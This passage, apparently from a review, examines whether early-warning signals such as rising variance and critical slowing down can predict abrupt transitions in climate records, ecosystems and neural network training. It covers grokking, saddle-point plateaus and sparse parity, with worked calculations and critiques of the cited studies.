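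Ditlevsen and Johnsen first simulated both cases in a landscape with two valleys. In one run, they changed the control parameter steadily so that the old valley would disappear after 900 time units. Variance and autocorrelation rose, and the system jumped shortly before the valley disappeared. In the other run, they left the landscape unchanged, waited for noise to cause a jump, and examined the 900 time units before it. Neither indicator gave warning. They then applied the same calculation to 17 warmings and found no significant rise in either indicator before any of them. The intervals between warmings also fit an exponential distribution, as expected for jumps caused by noise. They concluded that noise had caused the warmings and that predicting such events might be "wishful thinking".

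However, a missing signal is only weak evidence that noise caused a transition, because coarse data or slow background variation can hide a real signal. In *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*, Boers (2018) used isotope data at five-year steps and removed variations slower than a century. He found a significant rise in variance before 12 of 17 transitions, in autocorrelation before 7, and in both before 6. He repeated the search before randomly chosen dates to see how many such rises chance would produce, and judged the counts significant. But the dust record from the same core, which broadly follows the isotope record, showed a rise in both before only one transition.

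Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025) later ran a broader test in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, comparing six isotope series from four drilling sites and varying the statistical methods. They found fewer significant signals than before. Some measures of variability still gave more signals than chance would explain, but measures of correlation time, taken alone, did not, and most of the cores did not show a significant number of signals. They concluded that the results could not settle what caused the warmings.

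All these analyses infer recovery from natural fluctuations. Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, measured the response to actual disturbances, namely volcanic eruptions. The record contains 780 large eruptions, of which he discarded 34 that fell within the abrupt transitions. Single eruptions differ too much to compare, so he grouped the rest by how far the climate had progressed towards the next transition and measured each group's average response in eight properties of the ice, including isotopes, dust and sea salt.

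The direct test, which measures the response to eruptions, found no slowing before the warmings because the response stayed the same as they approached. Before the abrupt coolings that ended the warm periods, some important records showed a larger response and slower recovery. The usual statistical signs appeared in almost all eight records before both kinds of transition, though only weakly before the warmings, and often in records where the direct test found no slowing. The direct test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the background noise staying constant. But it averages over groups that each span a long period, so it could have missed slowing confined to the last decades before a warming. On this evidence, the same climate system may slow before jumping in one direction but not the other.

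### Chance jumps that look like successful warnings

Testing warning signs only on past jumps can also make them seem more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated 1,000 populations, each of which tends to die out once it falls below a threshold size. They kept all the settings constant, so the populations' stable state never weakened, but 266 collapsed by chance within 50,000 time units. They applied the usual rolling-window test to the period before each collapse, ending while the population was still above the threshold. Variance and autocorrelation showed strong upward trends more often in these cases than in the simulations as a whole.

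The escape itself produces these trends. A population on its way to the threshold moves quickly in one direction, so its successive values are similar and far from the average. If this movement takes up enough of the last windows, both indicators rise. A researcher who studied only the collapses would conclude that the population had been losing stability and that the method had detected it.

Another ecologist, John Drake, suggested that forecasters could use this pattern to predict chance jumps. Boettiger and Hastings responded by simulating a system that has only one valley, so it cannot jump to another. They selected the series with unusually large excursions and found the same upward trends before those excursions. An alarm based on this pattern would therefore go off even in systems that cannot change state.

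As a remedy, they recommend an experiment with many copies of the system, in which researchers keep the copies that did not jump. Such an experiment is hard to run on lakes and impossible for past climates, but easy with small networks, which researchers can train with many seeds.

### How often the usual signs fail

Even when the old valley really is disappearing, short records may not be enough to show it. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, examined a simulated population, water fleas in a laboratory tank and an Antarctic ice-core record from a past glaciation. For each data set they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold, then generated 500 artificial series from each. They could then count both missed transitions and false alarms. They compared the trend in variance with a likelihood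 test, which measures how much better the second model fits than the first. If the alarm threshold allows false alarms in 5 per cent of stable series, the detection rates are:

| Data set | Observations | Transitions detected by variance | Transitions detected by the likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Glaciation | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

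In the last two rows, variance does no better than an alarm that goes off at random in 5 per cent of all series. Lowering the threshold until variance detects 90 per cent of transitions raises the false alarm rate to 49 per cent for the simulated population, 81 per cent for the water fleas and 93 per cent for the glaciation. The likelihood test does much better, but it has an advantage because the artificial series come from the models it compares. Real systems seldom match a model so closely, so the test's perfect score for the glaciation doesn't show that it would predict real climate shifts.

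Some systems may give no sign even with unlimited data and little noise. Hastings and Wysham (2010), in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning*, argue that strong nonlinearity combined with a variable environment often leads to models without a smooth landscape. They simulated several such model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions and found that sudden shifts can occur without the usual indicators. In a simplified picture, a ball sits in a valley that keeps the same curvature right up to a cliff, and changing conditions move the cliff towards the bottom of the valley. The ball recovers equally fast from every small push until the cliff reaches it. The rule that a quiet system recovers more slowly before its limit of stability therefore holds only if the valley flattens smoothly.

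Warning signs have nevertheless appeared in an ecosystem before a large shift was complete. Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Signs of the shift appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the food web had finished changing. The comparison lake makes it less likely that weather or another shared influence produced them. But the food web had already begun to reorganise when the signs appeared, so the experiment is stronger evidence that a shift can be detected while it is happening than that it can be predicted beforehand.

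Slowing can also precede harmless changes. Boettiger and Hastings cite work by Kéfi and colleagues (2013) showing that variance and autocorrelation can rise before gentle transitions as well as before collapses. The two models of a valley show the same thing, because recovery near m = 0 is identical whether the order parameter then grows smoothly or jumps. Slowing alone therefore doesn't show that a jump is coming. To find out, an observer would need to know the landscape farther from m = 0, for example by pushing the system hard enough to see whether it settles in a different state.

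## Which kind of transition neural networks show

Most theories of transitions in neural networks describe how the fully trained network depends on a control parameter, such as weight decay, the amount of data or the width (the number of neurons per layer), much as a theory of magnets describes the state a magnet settles into at each temperature. But a developer wants a warning within a single run, where these settings usually stay fixed. If a small change in weight decay always changes the trained network only slightly, the transition in weight decay is continuous, but any one run might still reach its final state in a sudden jump.

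Some physicists are wary of the term "phase transition." According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Bahri and colleagues caution that deep learning operates far from equilibrium, so the term is a metaphor for a change in how training proceeds. When looking for warning signs, it is useful to ask of each theory whether the old state loses its stability during a training run.

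### Hidden layers and weight decay

Ziyin and Ueda (2022) give the cleanest classification in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. They studied deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, and asked which weights give the lowest loss at each strength of weight decay. When weight decay is strong, the best network's weights are all zero, so it has learned nothing. When weight decay is weaker, the best network uses its inputs. They use the size of the last layer's weights as the order parameter.

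They proved that the transition between these two states is continuous with one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and abrupt with two or more. A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Replace each layer by a single number b, and let the correct output equal the input. With n hidden layers, the network multiplies its input by b a total of n + 1 times, so the loss is

(bⁿ⁺¹ − 1)² + γ(n + 1)b²

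where γ is the strength of weight decay. With one hidden layer this becomes

b⁴ − 2(1 − γ)b² + 1

which is the single flattening valley of a continuous transition. The best b is zero until γ falls to 1, and then it grows smoothly as √(1 − γ). With two hidden layers the loss is

b⁶ − 2b³ + 3γb² + 1

Near zero, b² is much larger than b³, so b = 0 remains a valley, with curvature 6γ, until the weight decay γ reaches zero. A second valley appears when γ falls to 0.47. The two are equally deep at γ = 0.40, where the best b jumps from 0 to 0.79.

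In a run with fixed weight decay, neither network shows critical slowing down. The network with two hidden layers starts in a valley whose curvature stays at 6γ until noise carries the network out. If γ is below 1, the network with one hidden layer starts near the top of a hill, so it has no stable state to lose. A developer can therefore infer little about slowing during training from the order of the transition in weight decay.

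The kind of transition affects whether a network can get stuck. Ziyin and Ueda trained networks with two hidden layers from small and from larger initial weights. Over a wide range of weight decay, one of the two starting points led to a worse state. Networks with smooth nonlinear neurons showed the same orders of transition, but the theory may not cover the common ReLU neuron, whose response has a kink at zero.

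In another experiment, they started networks at zero and added noise to each step. With one hidden layer, the loss fell steadily. In deeper networks, it rose slowly and then dropped steeply, which they interpreted as a climb over a barrier. A slow rise alone would produce false alarms if used as a warning sign, because noise also raises the loss of a network that starts at the bottom of a valley with no way out.

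### Neurons that switch one at a time

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) presents a theory in which grokking looks abrupt. It analyses two nonlinear networks with one hidden layer, one learning a cubic function and the other modular addition. Both train with added noise until the statistics of their weights stop changing. The control parameter can be the noise, the amount of data or the width. For the cubic function, the order parameter is how closely a single neuron's incoming weights match the direction the function depends on.

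Each neuron has an old state near zero and a new state at a definite distance from it. At the transition the two become equally probable, and some neurons switch. This reduces the network's error, which weakens the pull on the remaining neurons, so neurons in both states coexist over a range of settings. The average over the network therefore changes gradually, even though each neuron jumps. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed state to droplets forming in a vapour. In their calculation for modular addition, it lasts while the variance of the noise falls from about 0.227 to 0.175, during which the network's error shrinks by 30 per cent.

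For modular addition, the formula for a single neuron has the same form as the two-valley model, with m², m⁴ and m⁶ terms. The m² term stays constant as the noise falls, so the neuron's fluctuations around the old state don't grow as the transition approaches, and measuring their variance would give no warning. Rubin and colleagues suggest looking instead for outliers, the few neurons that have already switched. These would resemble the nuclei that start freezing, and averaging over the whole layer could hide them.

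To test the theory, the researchers trained 200 networks on the cubic function at each of several sizes. The transition became sharper when width, input size and data increased together, as the theory predicts. But the theory describes networks that have reached equilibrium, and it replaces the training set with an average over all possible inputs. That averaging removes the gap between training and test accuracy that defines grokking. Separate experiments with limited data did show both the gap and the switching neurons.

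These results also limit how far Ziyin and Ueda's classification extends. Their linear networks with one hidden layer have a continuous transition, while Rubin and colleagues' nonlinear networks with one hidden layer have an abrupt one, so the number of layers alone does not determine which kind of transition a network shows.

### Training time as the control parameter

Žunkovič and Ilievski (2024), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, treat training time itself as the control parameter. Their simplest task is to separate positive from negative numbers when no example lies between −ε and ε. The network has a single adjustable threshold b. Without weight decay, training moves it according to

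b(t) = x̄ + (b₀ − x̄)exp(−t)

where b₀ is its starting value and x̄ the average of the training inputs. If b starts well above ε, it passes the smallest positive training example first, and training error reaches zero. Unseen examples between ε and b are still on the wrong side. Test error reaches zero only when b passes ε, at time

t = log((b₀ − x̄)/(ε − x̄))

With b₀ = 21, x̄ = 0.7 and ε = 1, that time is t = 4.2. Just before then, test error is proportional to the time remaining, so the transition is continuous. In a version where each class fills a ball in d dimensions, the error is proportional to the time remaining raised to the power (d + 1)/2, an example of a critical exponent.

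This transition is continuous but has no critical slowing down. If someone shifts the threshold, the displacement shrinks as exp(−t), equally fast at the transition and long before it. Test error reaches zero because the steadily moving threshold crosses the edge of the data, while the valley it moves in keeps its shape. The threshold gets closer to that edge beforehand, but measuring the distance requires knowing where the unseen examples begin.

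Small changes in the task can also change the order of the transition. Žunkovič and Ilievski trained a network to predict a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. When they gave the network features describing exactly these neighbourhoods, the average error jumped by 1/4. With randomly chosen features that also carried information about more distant cells, the error fell continuously, with exponents between about 0.7 and 0.9. A limitation of their simplest models is that typical training sets produce no visible delay, so the examples of grokking come from data deliberately shifted away from the boundary.

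When a network rarely sees an example twice, training time and the amount of data are nearly the same thing. This was true of the experiments in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, where Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on an artificial language. The language had a grammar and rules about which properties go with which things, such as that a man can walk but a telephone can't. Once a network had learned these general rules, its performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. The researchers explain the timing with percolation theory, which describes when random links join separate points into one large cluster.

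In this case the points are M things and K properties, and a link means that the two have appeared together. If each possible link is present with probability q, a thing has about qK properties, and each of these leads to about qM other things. The chain keeps growing if q²MK is greater than 1. For random links, a large cluster therefore appears at

q = 1/√(MK)

or after about √(MK) different pairings. With 1,000 things and 1,000 properties, that is 1,000 of the million possible pairings. With 4,000 properties it is 2,000, so four times as many properties only double the number of pairings needed. Lubana and colleagues use a percolation model to predict how the onset moves when they change the structure of the data, and they report that it predicts the shift seen in their transformers.

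Percolation is a continuous transition with a clear warning sign. Below the threshold, the average cluster size grows roughly as 1/(1 − q²MK), so it is about ten times its starting value when q²MK reaches 0.9. A developer could in principle compute this average from the training data without looking at the network. This would work only if the developer knew which links mattered and the network learned them as fast as they appeared.

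### Comparing tasks of different sizes

In a finite system, every transition is slightly rounded, so a single steep curve can't show whether the transition is a true one. Physicists therefore compare systems of different sizes, a method called finite-size scaling. At a true transition, the curves become steeper as the system grows and share a transition point, whereas in a smooth crossover the change stays gradual however large the system is.

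In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this method to addition modulo a prime p. They treated p as the system size and the share of the addition table used for training as the control parameter. Every network was a two-layer transformer of width 128, trained for up to 40,000 steps with the same weight decay.

Their order parameter, m, measures how concentrated the network's internal activity is. They fed held-out examples to the network, recorded the activations just before the output, and measured how much of the variance lay along each of the 128 principal directions. m is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the variance in the top five directions and the variance in the rest. If the top five hold half the variance, m is 0, and if they hold 90 per cent, it is 2.2. They averaged m over the last 40 measurements of each run, so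 it describes the end of training and not the approach to grokking.

To locate the transition, they used a version of the Binder cumulant, named after the physicist Kurt Binder:

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. If every seed gives the same non-zero m, U is 2/3. If m follows a normal distribution centred on zero, U is 0. Multiplying every m by the same factor leaves U unchanged, so it depends only on the shape of the distribution. At a continuous transition, this shape is the same for all large systems, and the curves of U for different sizes cross at one point.

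Bi and colleagues ran a broad sweep and then a finer one near the crossing, with 50 seeds for each combination of prime and training share:

| | Broad sweep | Finer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 13, from 53 to 251 | 6, from 149 to 397 |
| Training shares | 10, from 0.15 to 0.80 | 11, from 0.36 to 0.46 |
| Runs | 6,500 | 3,300 |
| Training share at the crossing | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
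| Akaike difference against a smooth crossover | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest U, extrapolated to infinite p | 0.00 ± 0.16 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings showed no significant drift with p, which supports a common transition point. Bi and colleagues also measured how much m varied between seeds and took the peak of this variation for each prime. They fitted the peaks with a power law, which grows without limit, and with a curve that levels off. They compared the two fits using the Akaike criterion, which here depends only on the quality of the fit because both formulas have two adjustable constants. The difference of 16.8 in the criterion makes the power law about 4,400 times as likely as the curve that levels off.

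That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the comparison involves only one levelling curve and primes that differ by a factor of less than eight. The peaks might still level off at larger p. The usual measure of variation in physics also multiplies the variance by the size of the system, whereas Bi and colleagues multiply it by the number of seeds, which is always 50. If an abrupt transition separated two states a fixed distance apart, the variance could never exceed a quarter of the square of that distance. Their measure would therefore level off, which would be counted as evidence for a smooth crossover under this test.

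The 40,000-step limit may also have stopped some runs near the crossing before they generalised, because generalisation takes much longer when less of the table is available. The measured transition would then be partly one between fast and slow learning, and longer runs might move it to a smaller training share.

### Why a negative Binder minimum doesn't settle the order

At the two largest primes, U fell below zero for some training shares. Physicists often see this near abrupt transitions, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a share s of the seeds ends at m = 1 and the rest at m = 0. Both averages in the formula then equal s, so

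U = 1 − 1/(3s)

which is negative when s is less than a third. If a tenth of the seeds reach the new state, U is −2.3.

But U can also be negative without two separate states. An exponential distribution has a single peak at zero and a long tail, and it gives U = −1. Even one unusual run could make U negative, because the fourth power gives large values so much weight. If 49 seeds give m = 1 and one gives m = 5, U is about −1.05. Researchers therefore also need a histogram with two separate peaks, one for each state, to establish an abrupt transition.

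Bi and colleagues looked for two peaks at the largest primes and found only one, so they leave the order of the transition unresolved. Their search could have missed a small second peak. One of their two tests required a wide gap with a similar number of seeds on each side, but in the calculation above, U turns negative only when the new state is in the minority. If a tenth of the 50 seeds were in the new state, the second peak would contain only five runs.

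### Escape from a trap

If an abrupt transition leaves a network in a metastable state, gradient noise could eventually move the network out of it, and the delay might look like grokking. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately created such a state in a linear network with two hidden layers and 170 weights. The task had a stronger and a weaker feature to learn. They trained the network with weight decay just strong enough to suppress the weaker feature, then reduced the weight decay and continued training.

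The trapped network stayed trapped for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data) and then abruptly learned the weaker feature. A network that started with both features suppressed took more than 10,000 epochs and learned them one after the other. A network with random initial weights took only about 10 epochs. The time to reach the final state thus depended strongly on the network's history, as one would expect if two states coexist.

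In the escape formula from the two-valley model, the logarithm of the average wait is proportional to the barrier height divided by the noise strength. In gradient descent, the noise strength is proportional to the learning rate η divided by the batch size B, so the logarithm of the wait should rise linearly with B/η. Ersoy and Wiesner measured escape times at five learning rates, with 50 seeds each, and found a nearly linear relationship (R² = 0.991, where 1 is a perfect fit).

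This is weaker support than it seems, because they kept the batch size at 64 throughout, and a lower learning rate slows every process, with or without a barrier. If the wait had simply been proportional to 1/η, the same plot at their five learning rates would still have given an R² of 0.91. The slope also implies a barrier of about 0.15, fifty times the 0.003 they calculate for the easiest route out. They attribute the difference to the network's many other directions, but in the formula they use, those directions multiply the wait by a factor that does not depend on the noise, which would shift the line without making it steeper.

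The experiments show that a trap can produce a long delay and then a sudden improvement, but they only partly match ordinary grokking. Ersoy and Wiesner trained a trapped network on only 25 examples to imitate the gap between training and test error. Test error stayed high for about 1,500 epochs and then fell sharply. But training error also plateaued and fell at the same time, whereas in ordinary grokking the network fits its training data long before test error falls. Ordinary grokking also starts from random weights, and the linear network did not get trapped when it started that way.

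Gradient noise can't be necessary for grokking in general either. Nanda and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so their runs had no such noise, but their networks still grokked. Their progress measures also improved during the plateau, which would not happen if the networks stayed in an unchanging loss valley.

### Grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass

A rival account of grokking involves no barrier and instead compares it to the slow relaxation of a glass. A glass can form when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallise, which leaves its molecules stuck in a disordered arrangement and rearranging ever more slowly. Ersoy and Wiesner report that Zhang and colleagues proposed this account after looking for the barrier implied by the abrupt-transition account and finding none. On this view, fitting the training data quickly is like rapid cooling, and the network then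 drifts slowly towards a state that generalises. Bi and colleagues think a transition explains their shared crossings more easily than a general slowdown does, but their measurements come from the end of training, so they don't show how the networks reached their final state.

Glassy behaviour does occur in some networks. Hertz and Tyrcha (2025), in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, trained networks to predict the next chord in Bach chorales. For each depth there was a critical width below which the training loss could not reach a chosen low value. Above that width, the time needed to reach the chosen loss was roughly inversely proportional to the distance from the critical width. With two hidden layers and a target loss of 0.01, the critical width was about 64, so a network of width 68 should need about four times as long as one of width 80.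 This is critical slowing down, but it can be observed only by comparing separate networks, not within a single run.

Within a run, Hertz and Tyrcha found ageing, the tendency of a glass to change more slowly as it gets older. In networks too narrow to fit their data, the movement of the weights depended on the ratio of elapsed time to the network's age. Weights that moved a certain distance between times 100 and 200 would move the same distance between times 1,000 and 2,000. Ageing slows the weights even when no jump is approaching, so it could cause false alarms in any method that looks for slower fluctuations. In the runs where Hertz and Tyrcha checked test loss, it reached its minimum early and then rose, so these networks did not grok.

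### Telling the kinds apart in practice

Small networks train quickly enough for experiments that could separate these accounts. One experiment is to train networks from several hundred random seeds close to the suspected transition and plot a histogram of their final order parameters. Two peaks with few runs between them suggest two separate states. The runs must be long enough for the histogram to stop changing, since at any fixed step some networks will have grokked and others not, even if no barrier separates them. The times at which networks grok are less informative. Žunkovič and Ilievski found two peaks in those times in models without a barrier, because some runs grokked while fast-changing weights were settling and others only after slow-changing weights had settled.

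Testing for hysteresis requires comparing networks that reach the same settings from different starting states. A researcher could take a network that has already generalised and continue training it on a smaller share of the table, or with different weight decay. If it keeps generalising at settings where new networks never learn to, the generalising and non-generalising states may both be stable there. Slow learning could produce the same result, so the researcher should check whether the difference persists when both runs are much longer.

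The easiest way to test the dependence on noise is to change the batch size while keeping the learning rate fixed, which alters the noise but not the average movement per step. If the barrier is five times the strength of the noise at a batch size of 64, doubling the batch should lengthen the average wait about 150-fold. A slow drift would take nearly the same number of steps. Waits at a barrier should also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation close to their mean, and training on the full data set at every step should stop the escapes.

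Comparing histograms from systems of different sizes can help distinguish an abrupt transition from a continuous one. In physics, the barrier at an abrupt transition usually grows with the system, so the two peaks separate more clearly in larger systems. If the transition is continuous, two peaks that appear in small systems merge as the system grows. For networks, it is hard to decide what counts as size. Bi and colleagues raised p to 397 but kept the width at 128, and they acknowledge that the network's capacity could become the bottleneck at much larger p. Repeating the experiment at several widths would show whether the transition comes from the task or from the network's limited capacity.

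## Flat loss near a saddle point: a skill grows before the loss falls

Some plateaus occur because the weights are near a saddle point, rather than in a flattening valley or behind a barrier. At a saddle point, the loss surface is level but curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, like a mountain pass. The gradient is zero there and small nearby, so training moves slowly even though no barrier blocks the way down. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) traces this idea to work by Fukumizu and Amari in 2000, who attributed plateaus to points where the gradient vanishes.

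Networks often start near a saddle point, because training usually begins with small random weights and the point where all weights are zero is often a saddle. A network can also reach a saddle later in training, by descending along the directions in which the loss curves upwards and slowing as it gets close.

### A network with two weights

The smallest example multiplies its input by a weight v and the result by a weight w. If the correct output is s times the input, the loss is

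(s − vw)²/2

Near v = w = 0, the loss is approximately s²/2 − svw. It falls if v and w grow with the same sign and rises if they grow with opposite signs, so the point is a saddle, with curvature −s in one direction and +s in the other.

This state is unstable from the start. A small displacement in the downhill direction grows as exp(st/τ), where τ is a time constant inversely proportional to the learning rate. A displacement in the uphill direction shrinks as exp(−st/τ), at the same rate throughout the plateau. The plateau is therefore not caused by critical slowing down, although the loss curve looks as if it were.

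Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how such a network leaves the saddle. Let a = vw be the strength of the skill (a and s no longer stand for the control parameter and the noise). Gradient descent changes it according to

τ da/dt = (v² + w²)(s − a)

If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, v² + w² is 2a, and the equation becomes

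τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The factor a makes growth slow at first, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight. The factor s − a stops the growth once the output is right. Starting from a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s exp(2st/τ)/(exp(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀)

and a reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

For s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Time t | Strength a | Loss, as a share of its starting value |
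|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 100% |
| 1.15τ | 0.0099 | 98% |
| 2.30τ | 0.091 | 83% |
| 3.45τ | 0.50 | 25% |
| 4.60τ | 0.91 | 0.8% |

In the first third of the time it takes to reach the half-way point, the strength grows tenfold and the loss falls by about 2 per cent. When the strength grows tenfold again, the loss falls by a further 15 points.

A larger linear network learns many such skills. In the theory, s measures how strongly a pattern in the inputs correlates with a pattern in the outputs, and each pair of patterns follows its own copy of the equation. Three skills with s = 1, 0.5 and 0.25, all starting at 0.001, reach their halfway points at 3.5τ, 6.2τ and 11τ, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) credits Jacot and colleagues with naming this behavior "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics,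 in which each saddle has fewer downhill directions than the last.

The exact solution assumes whitened inputs (uncorrelated features with equal variance) and initial weights that keep the skills from interfering with each other. Saxe and colleagues found that the solution was still a reasonable approximation for linear networks with small random initial weights, and for a nonlinear network on the same task. They expected how well it matched nonlinear networks to depend on the problem.

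### Predicting the jump from the plateau

While a is small, it grows as exp(2st/τ), so log a plotted against time is a straight line. If this line is extended, it reaches a = s at almost exactly the time when the actual value of a reaches s/2. With s = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, the line reaches 1 at 3.454τ, and a reaches 0.5 at 3.453τ. Two accurate measurements of a early in the plateau would therefore be enough to predict when the jump will happen.

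An error in the estimated growth rate shifts the predicted date of the jump in proportion to the time remaining. At t = 1.15τ, the half-way point is 2.30τ away. If the observer underestimates the growth rate by 10 per cent, the predicted jump comes 0.26τ too late. At t = 2.30τ, the same error makes the prediction only 0.13τ too late, so forecasts improve as the jump approaches. The observer also has to know roughly how large a will become, but the forecast is less sensitive to this. Overestimating the final value of a by a factor of two delays the predicted date by 0.35τ.

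The starting point has a similarly mild effect. Making a₀ ten times smaller delays the jump by 1.15τ, so seeds that give different initial weights produce jumps at somewhat different times. In an escape over a barrier, by contrast, two identical systems can jump at times that differ more than twentyfold.

The loss contains the same information in principle, because its drop from the starting value is about sa and also grows exponentially. But a 2 per cent drop is easy to miss if the loss varies by several per cent from batch to batch. A tenfold rise in a is much easier to see if the observer can measure a separately.

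The straight line also depends on the depth of the network. With a third layer of weights, and in suitable time units, the strength c of a linear network follows

dc/dt = c^(4/3)(s − c)

Its relative growth rate rises as c grows, so log c curves upwards. Starting from 0.001 with s = 1, c reaches the half-way point at t = 27, but a straight line fitted to log c at the very start predicts a jump at t = 69. For this network, c^(−1/3) follows a straight line. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the skill grows as well as how strong it is.

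### Direction before size

A network with many weights needs them to be large enough and to point in the right direction. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) found in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* that the direction can settle while the weights are still tiny and the loss is flat. They called this silent alignment.

In a linear network with two layers of weights whose initial size is proportional to σ, the first layer turns towards the direction that determines the output in a time of about 1/s, whatever the value of σ. The loss starts to fall much later, at a time proportional to ln(s/σ²)/s. With s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the time before the loss falls but barely affects when the first layer aligns, so smaller initial weights give more lead time.

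They measured alignment with the neural tangent kernel, a table with one entry for each pair of examples. Each entry records how much a small training step on one example would change the network's output on the other. The kernel is aligned with the task if these entries are large and positive for examples with similar correct outputs and negative for examples with opposite ones. Computing the alignment requires knowing the correct outputs but not how the trained network will produce them.

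In one experiment, a nonlinear network was trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones. The alignment had settled by about t = 50, and the loss began to fall at about t = 300. The same order held in a larger image network trained on 100 whitened photographs.

The separation between alignment and the fall in loss depends heavily on whitening. The features of ordinary images vary by very different amounts, so the kernel keeps changing direction while the loss falls, and the separation weakens. The separation also depends on depth, because in linear networks with three or more layers of weights, shrinking the initial weights delays alignment and the fall in loss by similar factors. Alignment still came first in the simulations, but the two times were not strongly separated.

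Once alignment levels off, it no longer helps predict when the jump will come, and an observer would have to track the kernel's growing size instead. Alignment also does not show that the network will generalise, because in the linear theory the kernel aligns with any training labels that a linear function can fit, including random ones.

### Sparse parity and the Fourier gap

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a task where a partly correct solution does almost no better than guessing. Each input is a row of n bits with values +1 or −1, and the correct answer y is the product of k of them. The network has to find which k bits matter. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets, and a network that uses two relevant bits and one irrelevant bit is right only half the time.

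Most of the networks stayed near 50 per cent accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly. Three results count against blind search, in which random changes to the weights eventually hit on the right bits, and against a random escape over a barrier. Blind search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of a million runs did. Runs with the same initial weights and different batches finished at similar times. Making the network much wider also did not speed up learning the way running many searches in parallel would.

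Barak and colleagues explain the progress by a small bias in the gradient, which they call a Fourier gap. Take a neuron that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that all its weights are 1 and that the loss is −y times its output. On average, a training step changes the weight of bit xᵢ in proportion to

the average of y·xᵢ·1[sum > 0]

where the last factor is 1 if the sum of the bits is positive and 0 if not. If xᵢ is relevant, it appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels, leaving a product of k − 1 bits. If it is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a product of k + 1 bits. Products of fewer bits correlate more strongly with the sign of the sum.

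For n = 5 and k = 2, the average is 3/16 for each relevant bit and −1/16 for each irrelevant one. The relevant weights therefore move three times as far, although the neuron's predictions are still no better than guesses. The Fourier gap is the difference between the absolute values of these averages, here 1/8. It shrinks as n grows, and the number of examples needed to detect it grows roughly as n^(k−1). For k = 4, doubling the number of bits requires about eight times as many examples.

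They proved that a two-layer network can learn sparse parity in this way if each initial weight is +1 or −1 and the batches are very large. With such large batches, one step is enough to reveal the relevant bits, so the proof doesn't explain the long plateaus of ordinary runs.

A separate proof shows a long plateau in an idealised network. This network divides the bits into k groups of n′ bits, with one relevant bit in each group, and multiplies together one weighted sum from each group. If all weights start at 1 and there is no gradient noise, the irrelevant weights stay where they are. For k = 3, each relevant weight v follows

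dv/dt = v²

so v = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. The irrelevant bits in each group add up to a random number of typical size √n′, and accuracy stays near 50 per cent until v is comparable with that. With n′ = 10,000, the calculation gives:

| Time t | Relevant weight v | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 66% |
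| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100% |

The network spends 97 per cent of the time at or barely above chance. Throughout that time, 1/v falls in a straight line that reaches zero at t = 1, so someone who knew which weights to watch could predict the jump from the first half of the run.

The evidence for ordinary networks comes from measurements rather than proofs. In ten runs with a single wave-shaped neuron, the Fourier gap was positive at the start and grew during training, which the theory doesn't explain. Barak and colleagues also tracked the largest distance any weight had moved from its initial value. A weight pushed at random moves a distance proportional to the square root of the number of steps, while a steady bias moves it a distance proportional to the number of steps.

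Barak and colleagues compared this distance with the movement of weights in networks trained on noise, and could tell the two apart while accuracy was still flat. Networks trained on noise never jump, so any alarm they triggered would be false. But Barak and colleagues presented the curves as a preliminary exploration and did not set an alarm threshold. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) also found gradual improvement inside networks before test accuracy jumped, including on sparse parity, though these networks had already fitted their training data.

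The plateau depends on the type of neuron as well as the task. Networks of 1,000 neurons that each raise their input to the kth power learned sparse parity without a plateau, and their error fell steadily from the beginning. The choice of neuron can thus determine whether the same kind of gradual progress is visible in the test score.

### Plateaus in transformers

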